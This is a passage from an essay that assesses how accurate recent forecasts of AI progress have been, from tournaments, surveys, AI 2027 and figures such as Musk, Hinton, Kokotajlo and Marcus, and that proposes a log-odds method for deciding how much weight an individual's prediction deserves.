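Son is also funding part of the future he predicts. Singh reports that SoftBank has committed billions of dollars to data centres that OpenAI is expected to use, and has taken out a $10 billion loan with safeguards linked to its OpenAI shares. If OpenAI reaches superintelligence in those data centres, Son will have helped to make his forecast come true. SoftBank's profits, its ability to borrow and the demand for its data centres could also all rise or fall with OpenAI. If all three do well, an evaluator should count that as little more than one correct prediction.

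David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, told Reuters that SoftBank was now betting on "red or black, either lose everything or gain everything". Even such a clear result would only partly test Son's view of AI. OpenAI could become hugely profitable without building superintelligence, or a rival could build it first and leave SoftBank with its debts. On the other side of the bet, Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors recommends short selling SoftBank's shares, which pays off if the price falls. If it does, he will be right about the shares, but AI may still advance as fast as Son expects.

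## How recent forecasts of AI have turned out

SoftBank's share price is an indirect test of Son's view of AI, but more direct tests of AI forecasts now exist. Since 2021, researchers have asked several kinds of people for dated predictions of AI progress, and many of those dates have passed. The results show how well superforecasters, AI experts, enthusiasts and the heads of AI companies have predicted AI itself, without assuming that a good record in geopolitics or business carries over.

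### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast near and distant events, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the forecasts scored.

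Four questions were about the results of AI systems on standard tests, or benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

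Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave every result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results were not independent, because all of them depended on how fast the same kind of AI model improved. If they had been independent, multiplying the ratios would show that the evidence favoured the experts by about 65 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, they count as about 1.6 independent predictions, and the evidence favours the experts by roughly 5 to 1.

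The climate questions give another reason for caution. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Their better AI forecasts may come as much from a habit of expecting technology to advance quickly as from knowing more about AI.

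Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

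The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat the assumption that trends continue. It therefore makes sense to compare a famous person's forecast of AI with a group's median and with the trend, since both are harder to beat than another individual's forecast.

The tournament also tested an assumption behind much of this subject, that people who are right about the near future deserve more trust about the distant one. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so participants' accuracy did not help in choosing between the optimists and the pessimists.

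The tournament could have missed a modest link between short-term accuracy and views of the long-term danger. Its 38 questions, only some of them about AI, measure a person's accuracy roughly, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is. Even so, the tournament doesn't support the claim that good short-term forecasters hold a particular view of that danger.

### Are superforecasters always slow about AI?

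An earlier contest had much the same result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. The crowd on Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

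More recent results suggest that superforecasters can catch up. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew on 339 experts, broadly defined. One of the early surveys included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers, along with 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public (LEAP, 2025).

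The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the "time horizon" that METR, an AI testing organisation, measures. This is the length of software task, judged by how long a human expert would need, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The best system's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model from Anthropic.

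That passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months of the year left. All three groups had probably underestimated progress again, but the superforecasters no longer expected the slowest progress. They expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters had also revised their views more. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have affected society by 2040, those who answered both the first and the eighth survey raised their average by 0.39 points, while the experts raised theirs by 0.20. Someone who revises forecasts readily can start out wrong about a new subject and still become a good guide to it, so it helps to check whether a forecaster's underestimates are recent.

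Both groups expect AGI later than Demis Hassabis does. The experts' median forecast for when most panel members would agree that AGI exists was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047, assuming this happens this century. LEAP's definition requires an affordable system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work.

Questions that the panel itself will settle need careful reading because they ask people to predict other panel members' opinions. Readers criticised how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported an early question of this kind, about which of several scenarios would come true, and the institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

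### What 421 enthusiasts expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked its readers to forecast where AI would be by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research institute, published the results in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most of the 421 participants followed AI Digest on social media or subscribed to its newsletter. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction.

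| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
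| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and predicting no change would have failed badly on all five benchmarks. The forecasts were a little less impressive than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% by the time the organisers updated the starting figures. From that higher base, respondents expected the SWE-bench score to rise about 16 points, but it rose 9.

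Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were much less accurate. Respondents expected revenue to slightly more than triple from a figure that was already out of date. Epoch AI calculates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. The same people expected public concern to rise to about five times its earlier level, but it hardly moved, so predicting no change would have been far more accurate.

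The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much from, but respondents underestimated how much a model could help a beginner make a dangerous weapon.

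People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast higher benchmark results than people who expected it later. The second group was only slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Eli Lifland, one of the people behind the scenario AI 2027, expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil does. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between them is how strongly they treat benchmark scores as evidence of progress toward human-level AI. Two people can forecast the same score for next year and still disagree by decades about AGI. When both sides give a result about the same probability, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it provides almost no evidence about which of them is right about AGI.

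### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about a fictional company whose AI systems automate its research and become superintelligent within about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues included many figures that readers could check later. In February 2026 the project published its own check, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

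For each quantity, they estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the story, where 1 means exactly on schedule. Their overall figure was about 0.65. At that pace, an event two years into the story would happen after about three years and one month.

AI 2027's predictions for 2025 varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. AI also sped up programming at AI companies less than predicted. Kokotajlo and his colleagues came to think this gap was largely due to their having overestimated the starting point.

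The 65% depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and those were mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of AI's abilities than the other measures. That gives 58% to 66%. Their choice is reasonable, and it made their own predictions look worse. They also found an error in a graph they had published. Progress in METR's time horizons was 66% as fast as the line on the graph, but 104% as fast as the line their model should have produced.

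They thought most of the story's descriptions of 2025 had held up. They admitted that some of these were easy, such as an account of how companies train AI models that was already true when they wrote it. A harder prediction was wrong. The story had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the grading method had also changed, and it now left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench. The worst miss was a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, which had not risen as the story predicted. The graders wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but they had chosen the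 measure themselves, and Ray Kurzweil's critics objected to this sort of second thought. The graders accepted another miss outright. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

Todd points out that the scenario described the single path its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts. Lifland, for instance, gave AI an even chance of outperforming the best programmers by 2030, while the scenario had this happen in March 2027. The writers' dates moved later during 2025, but in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

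AI 2027 has predicted faster progress than has occurred, but it has been closer than most forecasts. The predictions graded so far cover only the lead-up to its best-known claims, that AI will take over AI research and soon afterwards surpass humans at everything. Those claims cannot be scored yet. They may also have become harder to score, because the group now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast date that passes after a government has slowed development would therefore not count as a miss.

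### Thirty years early

AI researchers made the largest forecasting error of the period. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. In December 2024, the group asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

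AI did it 21 months later. In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the system showed the equations can sometimes "blow up". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. Todd adds that by October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

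LEAP's experts had been less pessimistic in 2025. Their median chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, or substantially help to, was 60%, with answers ranging from 30% to 81%. Their question was easier because it counted help from AI and allowed 15 years. Todd, who took part in LEAP, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. His Brier score is 0.86, against 0.16 for someone who said 60% by 2040, but the 60% forecast was much safer. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected the breakthrough, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

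Researchers who publish on AI know today's methods well, but this result is a strong reason not to assume they can predict dates. Wise looked at technology forecasts from before 1940 and likewise found that expertise in a field did not make people better at forecasting it. The AI researchers' date was too late, whereas Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky had predicted dates that were too early. Adding decades to the researchers' date to correct for the errors of the 1960s would therefore have made it less accurate.

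### Were the company leaders right?

Todd's comparison covers the 18 months to October 2026 and includes his own forecasts. He found that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and experts did better. Todd suggests that anyone who expected a development in six to 18 months when the leaders said six would have done pretty well.

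Todd's figures for the groups that forecast slower progress are sound. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, predicting 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For the end of 2026, he predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and AI scored 53% a year before that.

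Part of his explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew in early 2025 whether that would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, as a careful forecaster's would be when the signal is noisy. They underestimated progress because the faster trend continued, but that doesn't make the method bad. Someone who had simply assumed the faster trend would continue would have been right partly by luck.

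His verdict on the company leaders is much less secure. They seldom give probabilities, so the verdict depends on which statements one collects and how one reads them. It is also generous to call them "only a little" too optimistic. Under Todd's rule, events take between one and three times as long as the leaders say. Tripling a six-month forecast adds only a year, which hardly matters, but the same rule would turn Hassabis's two to three years for AGI into two to nine years. No one has tested whether the rule holds for forecasts that long.

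*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from a small unsigned website called the AI Forecast Ledger, used a stricter standard and gave harsher grades. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the four were by heads of AI companies. Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected it to be writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

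The two verdicts are compatible, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. But neither rests on a fair sample. The Ledger says it collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than the rest, and Todd's sample of five is very small.

The Ledger also shows how much a forecast's grade depends on the grader. It counted Altman's prediction about agents joining the workforce in 2025 as wrong. AI 2027 made nearly the same claim about that year, that AI systems would "function more like employees", and its writers graded that passage "fairly accurate".

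### How far these results can be trusted

Nearly all of these forecasts come from one short period in which AI improved quickly, so anyone who habitually expects fast progress was bound to look good. The best check is how the same people did on things that moved slowly. The experts in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in green technology, and AI 2027 overestimated public concern, OpenAI's valuation and SWE-bench scores. Those misses suggest that the forecasters were right about AI partly because it happened to improve quickly in this period.

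The survey of 421 people allows a rougher check. Its median forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percentages missed by 10.1 points on average. Adding ten points to each forecast would have reduced the average miss only to 9.8, so extra optimism would have made almost no difference in that group. It would have helped a great deal among LEAP's more cautious members. Whether a bold forecaster did well in these years therefore depended heavily on whom the grader compared them with.

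The results are also closely related. FrontierMath scores, programming scores, time horizons and the revenue of AI companies all rise when the same few models improve. Todd's two bad misses on benchmarks are therefore little more than one mistake about the speed of progress. Superforecasters predicted progress that was too slow in three separate contests, which is stronger evidence because different people took part over several years. Still, they were all forecasting the same trend, and this bias had faded by the spring of 2026.

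Several of the graders were judging themselves or their friends. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded AI 2027, which they co-wrote, Todd graded his own forecasts, and the AI Futures Project helped write up a survey whose questions reflect its view of what matters. Such grading does less harm here than it did with Kurzweil, because a benchmark score leaves little room for interpretation and all of the graders reported results that embarrassed them. It matters more when claims are loosely worded or when graders choose which figures to average.

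With those allowances, it is fairly safe to say that success at geopolitical forecasting gave people no advantage in predicting AI up to 2025, that working in AI gave them a small advantage at best, and that most informed people underestimated how well AI would do on measurable tasks. It is plausible that company leaders are only slightly too optimistic in their claims about the next year or so, but this is unproven for claims about later years.

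None of this evidence tests forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In both the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey, people who were more accurate over one to three years did not tend to hold any particular view of the long term. A better test will come in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions fall due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

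## Deciding how much weight a person's AI prediction deserves

A listener who has to plan now can't wait until 2030 to learn who was right about AGI. In the meantime, the listener can start from a reference forecast that doesn't depend on the person making the prediction, then move toward that person's forecast. How far to move depends on how much relevant evidence the person's track record contains.

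### How far to move

The calculation uses log-odds instead of percentages. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% chance has odds of 1/9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The listener takes a weighted average of the two forecasts, giving the person's forecast a weight of w:

new log-odds = (1 − w) × reference log-odds + w × person's log-odds

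w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the effective number of relevant predictions in the person's track record, and k sets how much evidence the listener demands. When n equals k, the person's forecast counts as much as the reference. The weight never reaches 1, which would be full trust, and getting close takes more evidence when k is larger.

Suppose the reference forecast gives an event a 10% chance (log-odds of −2.2), a famous person gives it 90% (log-odds of 2.2), and k is 20. If the person's record amounts to two independent predictions, the weight w is 2/22, or 0.09, and the listener's estimate rises to about 14%. If it amounts to five, w is 0.2 and the estimate rises to about 21%.

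A plain average of the percentages would have given 17% and 26%, which is not very different. The choice of method matters more for unlikely events. If the reference is 1 in 1,000, the person says 90% and w is 0.2, a plain average gives 18%, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.6%. Plain averages would let anyone who sounded certain make almost any event look fairly likely.

The formula for w has the same form as the correction for luck in sport. For the teams whose records were half skill and half luck after 74 games, k is 74, and after 296 games skill's share is 296 / (296 + 74), or 80%. Analysts can calculate k for sport because they have results for a whole league, but there are no comparable results for people who forecast technology, so k is a judgement. Twenty is a reasonable choice because someone who is right 80% of the time on even-odds questions needs about 15 independent predictions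 to stand out from a guesser, and someone right 70% of the time needs about 37. The table shows how the answer changes with k when the reference is 10% and the person says 90%.

| Effective predictions | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 50% | 21% | 14% |
| 20 | 79% | 50% | 28% |

Even an easily convinced listener should stay far below 90% if the record is worth only two predictions. It is best to choose k before looking at who is speaking, because people tend to demand less evidence from those they already agree with.

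Since n measures only the amount of evidence, the formula would give a weight of one half even to somebody with 20 independent misses. The listener should therefore enter the probability that the person's record supports, rather than the one the person announced. If the claims someone makes with 90% confidence come true 40% of the time, the figure to enter is 40%. A long, bad record then puts a lot of weight on a low number. When a record is too short to show how often the person is right, the listener has to use the announced figure, but w will be small, so that figure will have little effect on the result.

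### Subject, inside knowledge, interest and bias

Past predictions should count toward n only to the extent that they resemble the new claim. Suppose a founder's record is worth ten independent predictions, four about what AI can do and six about consumer products. If the listener counts each of the six as a quarter of a prediction, n is 5.5. The founder's 90% then raises the listener's reference from 10% to 22%, instead of to 32% if all ten counted fully.

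The head of an AI laboratory may have tested a model that the public won't see for months, so their claims about the next release deserve extra weight. A listener could allow for this by adding a few predictions to n. Their claims about 2035 deserve almost no extra weight, because the models of that year haven't been built. Outsiders find it hard to tell inside knowledge from salesmanship, but they can check whether the person's earlier hints about unreleased products came true more often than outsiders' guesses about the same products.

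Financial and political interests matter because they lead people to say things whether or not they believe them. Suppose a chief executive who is raising money would have a 90% chance of publicly predicting AGI within three years if he expected it, and a 60% chance if he didn't. His prediction then multiplies the odds that he believes it by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If he instead announced that his product would be two years late, listeners should take him much more seriously, because few executives would say that unless they had to. Campaigners who raise funds by warning of disaster also have an interest, as do sceptics whose readers pay for scepticism. But an interest doesn't prove that a forecast is insincere, since people who expect AGI soon will naturally invest in it.

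A steady bias is easy to correct. Someone whose projects always take twice as long as promised is a useful forecaster, because a listener can double the estimate before deciding how much weight to give it. This works only if the past delays were similar. If one project arrived on time and another took eight times as long as promised, the record doesn't provide a reliable multiplier for the next one.

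The reference forecast can already include the person's opinion. When a well-known founder announces a date, members of a forecasting panel read it and some adjust their forecasts. A listener who starts from that panel's median and then moves toward the founder's date counts the founder's opinion twice. Starting from a forecast made before the announcement avoids the problem.

### Elon Musk's dates

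For *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and M. searched Musk's posts, interviews and press coverage and found 43 predictions whose stated or implied deadlines had passed. Seven of them, or 16%, had come true on time, including 2 of the 17 about Tesla and cars and 2 of the 10 about his rocket company SpaceX. Musk has written that he generally aims for a date he has an even chance of meeting, so about half of the 43 should have come true on time.

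The count may be a little harsh on Musk. Greenberg and M. left out predictions that he could easily fulfil himself, and they acknowledge that his failures may be easier to find than his successes. They also had to infer some deadlines. In 2012, for example, he said that China's property crisis would be enormous and that the authorities couldn't hide it "for much longer". Chinese developers did get into severe trouble, but only from 2021, so he was right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

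Many of the 43 predictions were related. With a correlation of 0.5 within each topic, they are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. If each of those 13 had an even chance of coming true, two or fewer would do so only about 1% of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain Musk's overconfidence.

Of Elon Musk's predictions, those about self-driving cars are the most relevant to AI. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in April 2019 he said more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. In July 2025, a month after a small pilot began in Austin, he said the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that a year later it had spread to only a handful of other cities. Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles,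 380,000 of them without a safety monitor in the car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March.

Since 2016, Musk has pitched customers a car that takes them anywhere while they sleep. Tesla's latest target date for letting customers' own cars drive unsupervised is the second quarter of 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. Even then, owners would have to add their cars to Tesla's managed fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only where that fleet operates.

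He has also had successes. In June 2025 he predicted that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by the 28th, and one did. He was also right that cars would learn to drive themselves, as Waymo's mileage shows, but he deserves little credit for this because in 2015 many people in the industry expected the same. His better forecasts tend to be about events a few weeks away that his own company controls.

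Musk's delays are too irregular for a listener to correct his dates by multiplying them by a fixed number. The factory delivery took no longer than he said. Complete autonomy in customers' cars has already taken more than five times as long as he said in 2015, and it hasn't arrived. For several years running he said that full self-driving would come that year or the next, so those forecasts contained almost no information about the date.

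Elon Musk's predictions about AI have started to follow the same pattern. In 2022 he suggested that AGI would arrive by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged him to bet on it. Asked in May 2024 how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year", and by the end of 2025 he was talking about 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). In September 2026 he said that AI could outperform humans in every field by the end of 2027 or 2028, according to Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026). The 2029 date he suggested in 2022 is later than any he has given since, and it may turn out to be the most accurate.

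Musk also has a large financial interest in sounding optimistic. Tesla's shares trade at more than 166 times expected earnings, according to BNN Bloomberg, because investors are counting on robotaxis and humanoid robots. The shares fell 9.8% the day after he and his executives spoke more cautiously in July 2026, though other company news may have contributed. Marcus says Musk always errs in the direction that raises the share price. Tesla's admission that customers must wait until 2027 is therefore more believable than its earlier promises, at least as evidence that the feature won't come sooner.

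His claim that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 might have a reference forecast of 5%. The self-driving and AI predictions are worth about three independent ones, so w is 3/23. His overall record supports a probability of about 16%, which raises the listener's estimate from 5% to 6%. Someone who ignored his misses and treated the claim as 90% likely would reach only 9%.

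### Geoffrey Hinton on neural networks and radiologists

Hinton, a computer scientist, worked for decades on neural networks when most AI researchers expected little from them. These programs, which learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for helping develop them. If only one informed researcher in ten shared his view in the 1990s that neural networks were promising, the likelihood ratio could be as high as 10.

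At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the modern form of neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, and added, "It might be 10 years" (quoted in The New Republic). Ten years have now passed. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had around 260 radiologists in 2016 and over 400 by 2025 (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26% over 30 years (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

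Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, that he meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). This is partly fair. Ten years after his prediction, Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* treats it as a real possibility that AI reads certain images more reliably than a skilled radiologist, though it still makes some mistakes that people wouldn't. But he gave the narrower meaning only after the outcome was known, and his advice about training made sense only under the broad one. A physician writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

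His new forecast is that AI and radiologists together will interpret most medical images. He gave no deadline, so it can't fail.

Hinton's record therefore justifies different weights for different claims. His views on what neural networks will eventually be able to do deserve more weight, because he was right about a large question of that kind that most of his colleagues got wrong. He has made only one closely relevant prediction about how soon a profession will lose its work, and it failed. Even a success would have given him a weight of only 1/21 on such questions, enough to raise a 10% estimate to 12%. The radiology forecast depended on what else radiologists do all day and how many scans doctors would order, and his expertise didn't help with either. He left Google in 2023, so he has less money at stake than the head of an AI company, but people with no financial stake can also misjudge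 a job they have never done.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's story of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like" that described each year from 2022 to 2026. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an admirer graded 35 of the essay's claims about the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
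|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That makes 54% fully right, or 67% with half credit for the middle column. The share that was fully right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The grader spent about an hour scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed some scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some claims were vague, such as "The hype is building". Others were precise and nearly right, such as the amount of computing the largest training run of 2024 would use. Claims about technology did better than claims about its effects on society, as Wise found for forecasts made before 1940.

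Kokotajlo reviewed the whole essay himself in an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had foreseen that companies would stop relying on bigger models alone and would let models write notes to themselves before answering, then combine several models into what he called "bureaucracies". Developers now call the notes chains of thought and the bureaucracies agents. He had also expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant and said that AI would not yet have raised economic growth.

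Kokotajlo's largest error was expecting AI to make propaganda so effective that American liberals and conservatives would be using separate internet services by 2026. He also thought that new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024, and that developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write AI 2027, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo had got everything right, then immediately listed exceptions, including US restrictions on chip exports to China, which Kokotajlo had predicted for 2024 but which came in 2022.

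The essay is famous because its predictions turned out well, so Kokotajlo's later predictions are a fairer test of his skill. AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred but came closer than most forecasts, so his later record is also good, though less striking.

The 35 claims rest on perhaps four ideas, about larger models, agents, chips and propaganda. If the claims were divided evenly among them, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would be worth about seven independent predictions. Roughly half of those are relevant to when AI will fully automate programming, so n is about 4 and w is 1/6. Kokotajlo's median date for that was 2029 when the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027, and he later moved it to mid-2028. A listener who would otherwise have given it a 25% chance by mid-2028 should now say about 29%. The change is small partly because a median date claims only a 50%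 chance. Under this method, people who state moderate probabilities have less influence but also risk less if they are wrong.

Kokotajlo takes a broadly similar view of how much his essay should count. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, and that his success should change her mind by an amount that is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He added that AI 2027 covers fewer years than the essay did but more technological changes, including AI taking over AI research. His record is therefore less relevant to the later parts of that story than to the next step in AI agents.

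### Gary Marcus's doubts

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has so far won his public argument with Musk, who predicted human-superior AGI by the end of 2025. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet against that date and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk's date was wrong, but if 95% of informed people also expected it to be, Marcus's success is only weak evidence of skill, with a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.95 = 1.05.

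His older calls could be worth more. He says he anticipated in 2001 that large neural networks would hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, and that he warned in 2016 that unusual situations would be a serious and stubborn problem for driverless cars. Tesla's delays are consistent with the 2016 warning, while Waymo's mileage shows that engineers could make substantial progress despite the problem. The 2001 prediction would be an impressive minority view if the original text states it plainly.

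But he also called Eric Schmidt's forecast of a breakthrough in mathematics "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, little more than a year after Schmidt spoke. If "pure fantasy" meant a 5% chance, the miss adds 0.90 to his Brier total. Most AI researchers were wrong about this too, so it doesn't make him worse than his profession, but it counts heavily against him as a guide to what AI can't do soon, because people consult him on that subject.

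Some of Marcus's most important claims are still unresolved. The bet that he and Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur and writer, offered Musk concerns 2029. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, discussed what AI would achieve by the end of 2027, and Marcus set out ten challenges for it, such as writing a novel that deserves a Pulitzer Prize. On 2 September 2026 he judged that AI had met approximately none of them. Someone else should do the final count, because Marcus is a party to the argument and the field has moved quickly since he made that judgment.

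A few remembered predictions are not a full track record, and a sceptic's correct predictions are mostly easy ones. Crediting Marcus with two effective predictions would be fair until someone scores the rest. Suppose the reference forecast gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and Marcus's confidence implies a 5% chance. With k at 20, the estimate falls to 26%. A bold optimist with an equally thin record would move it about as little.

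### Shane Legg and dates that haven't arrived

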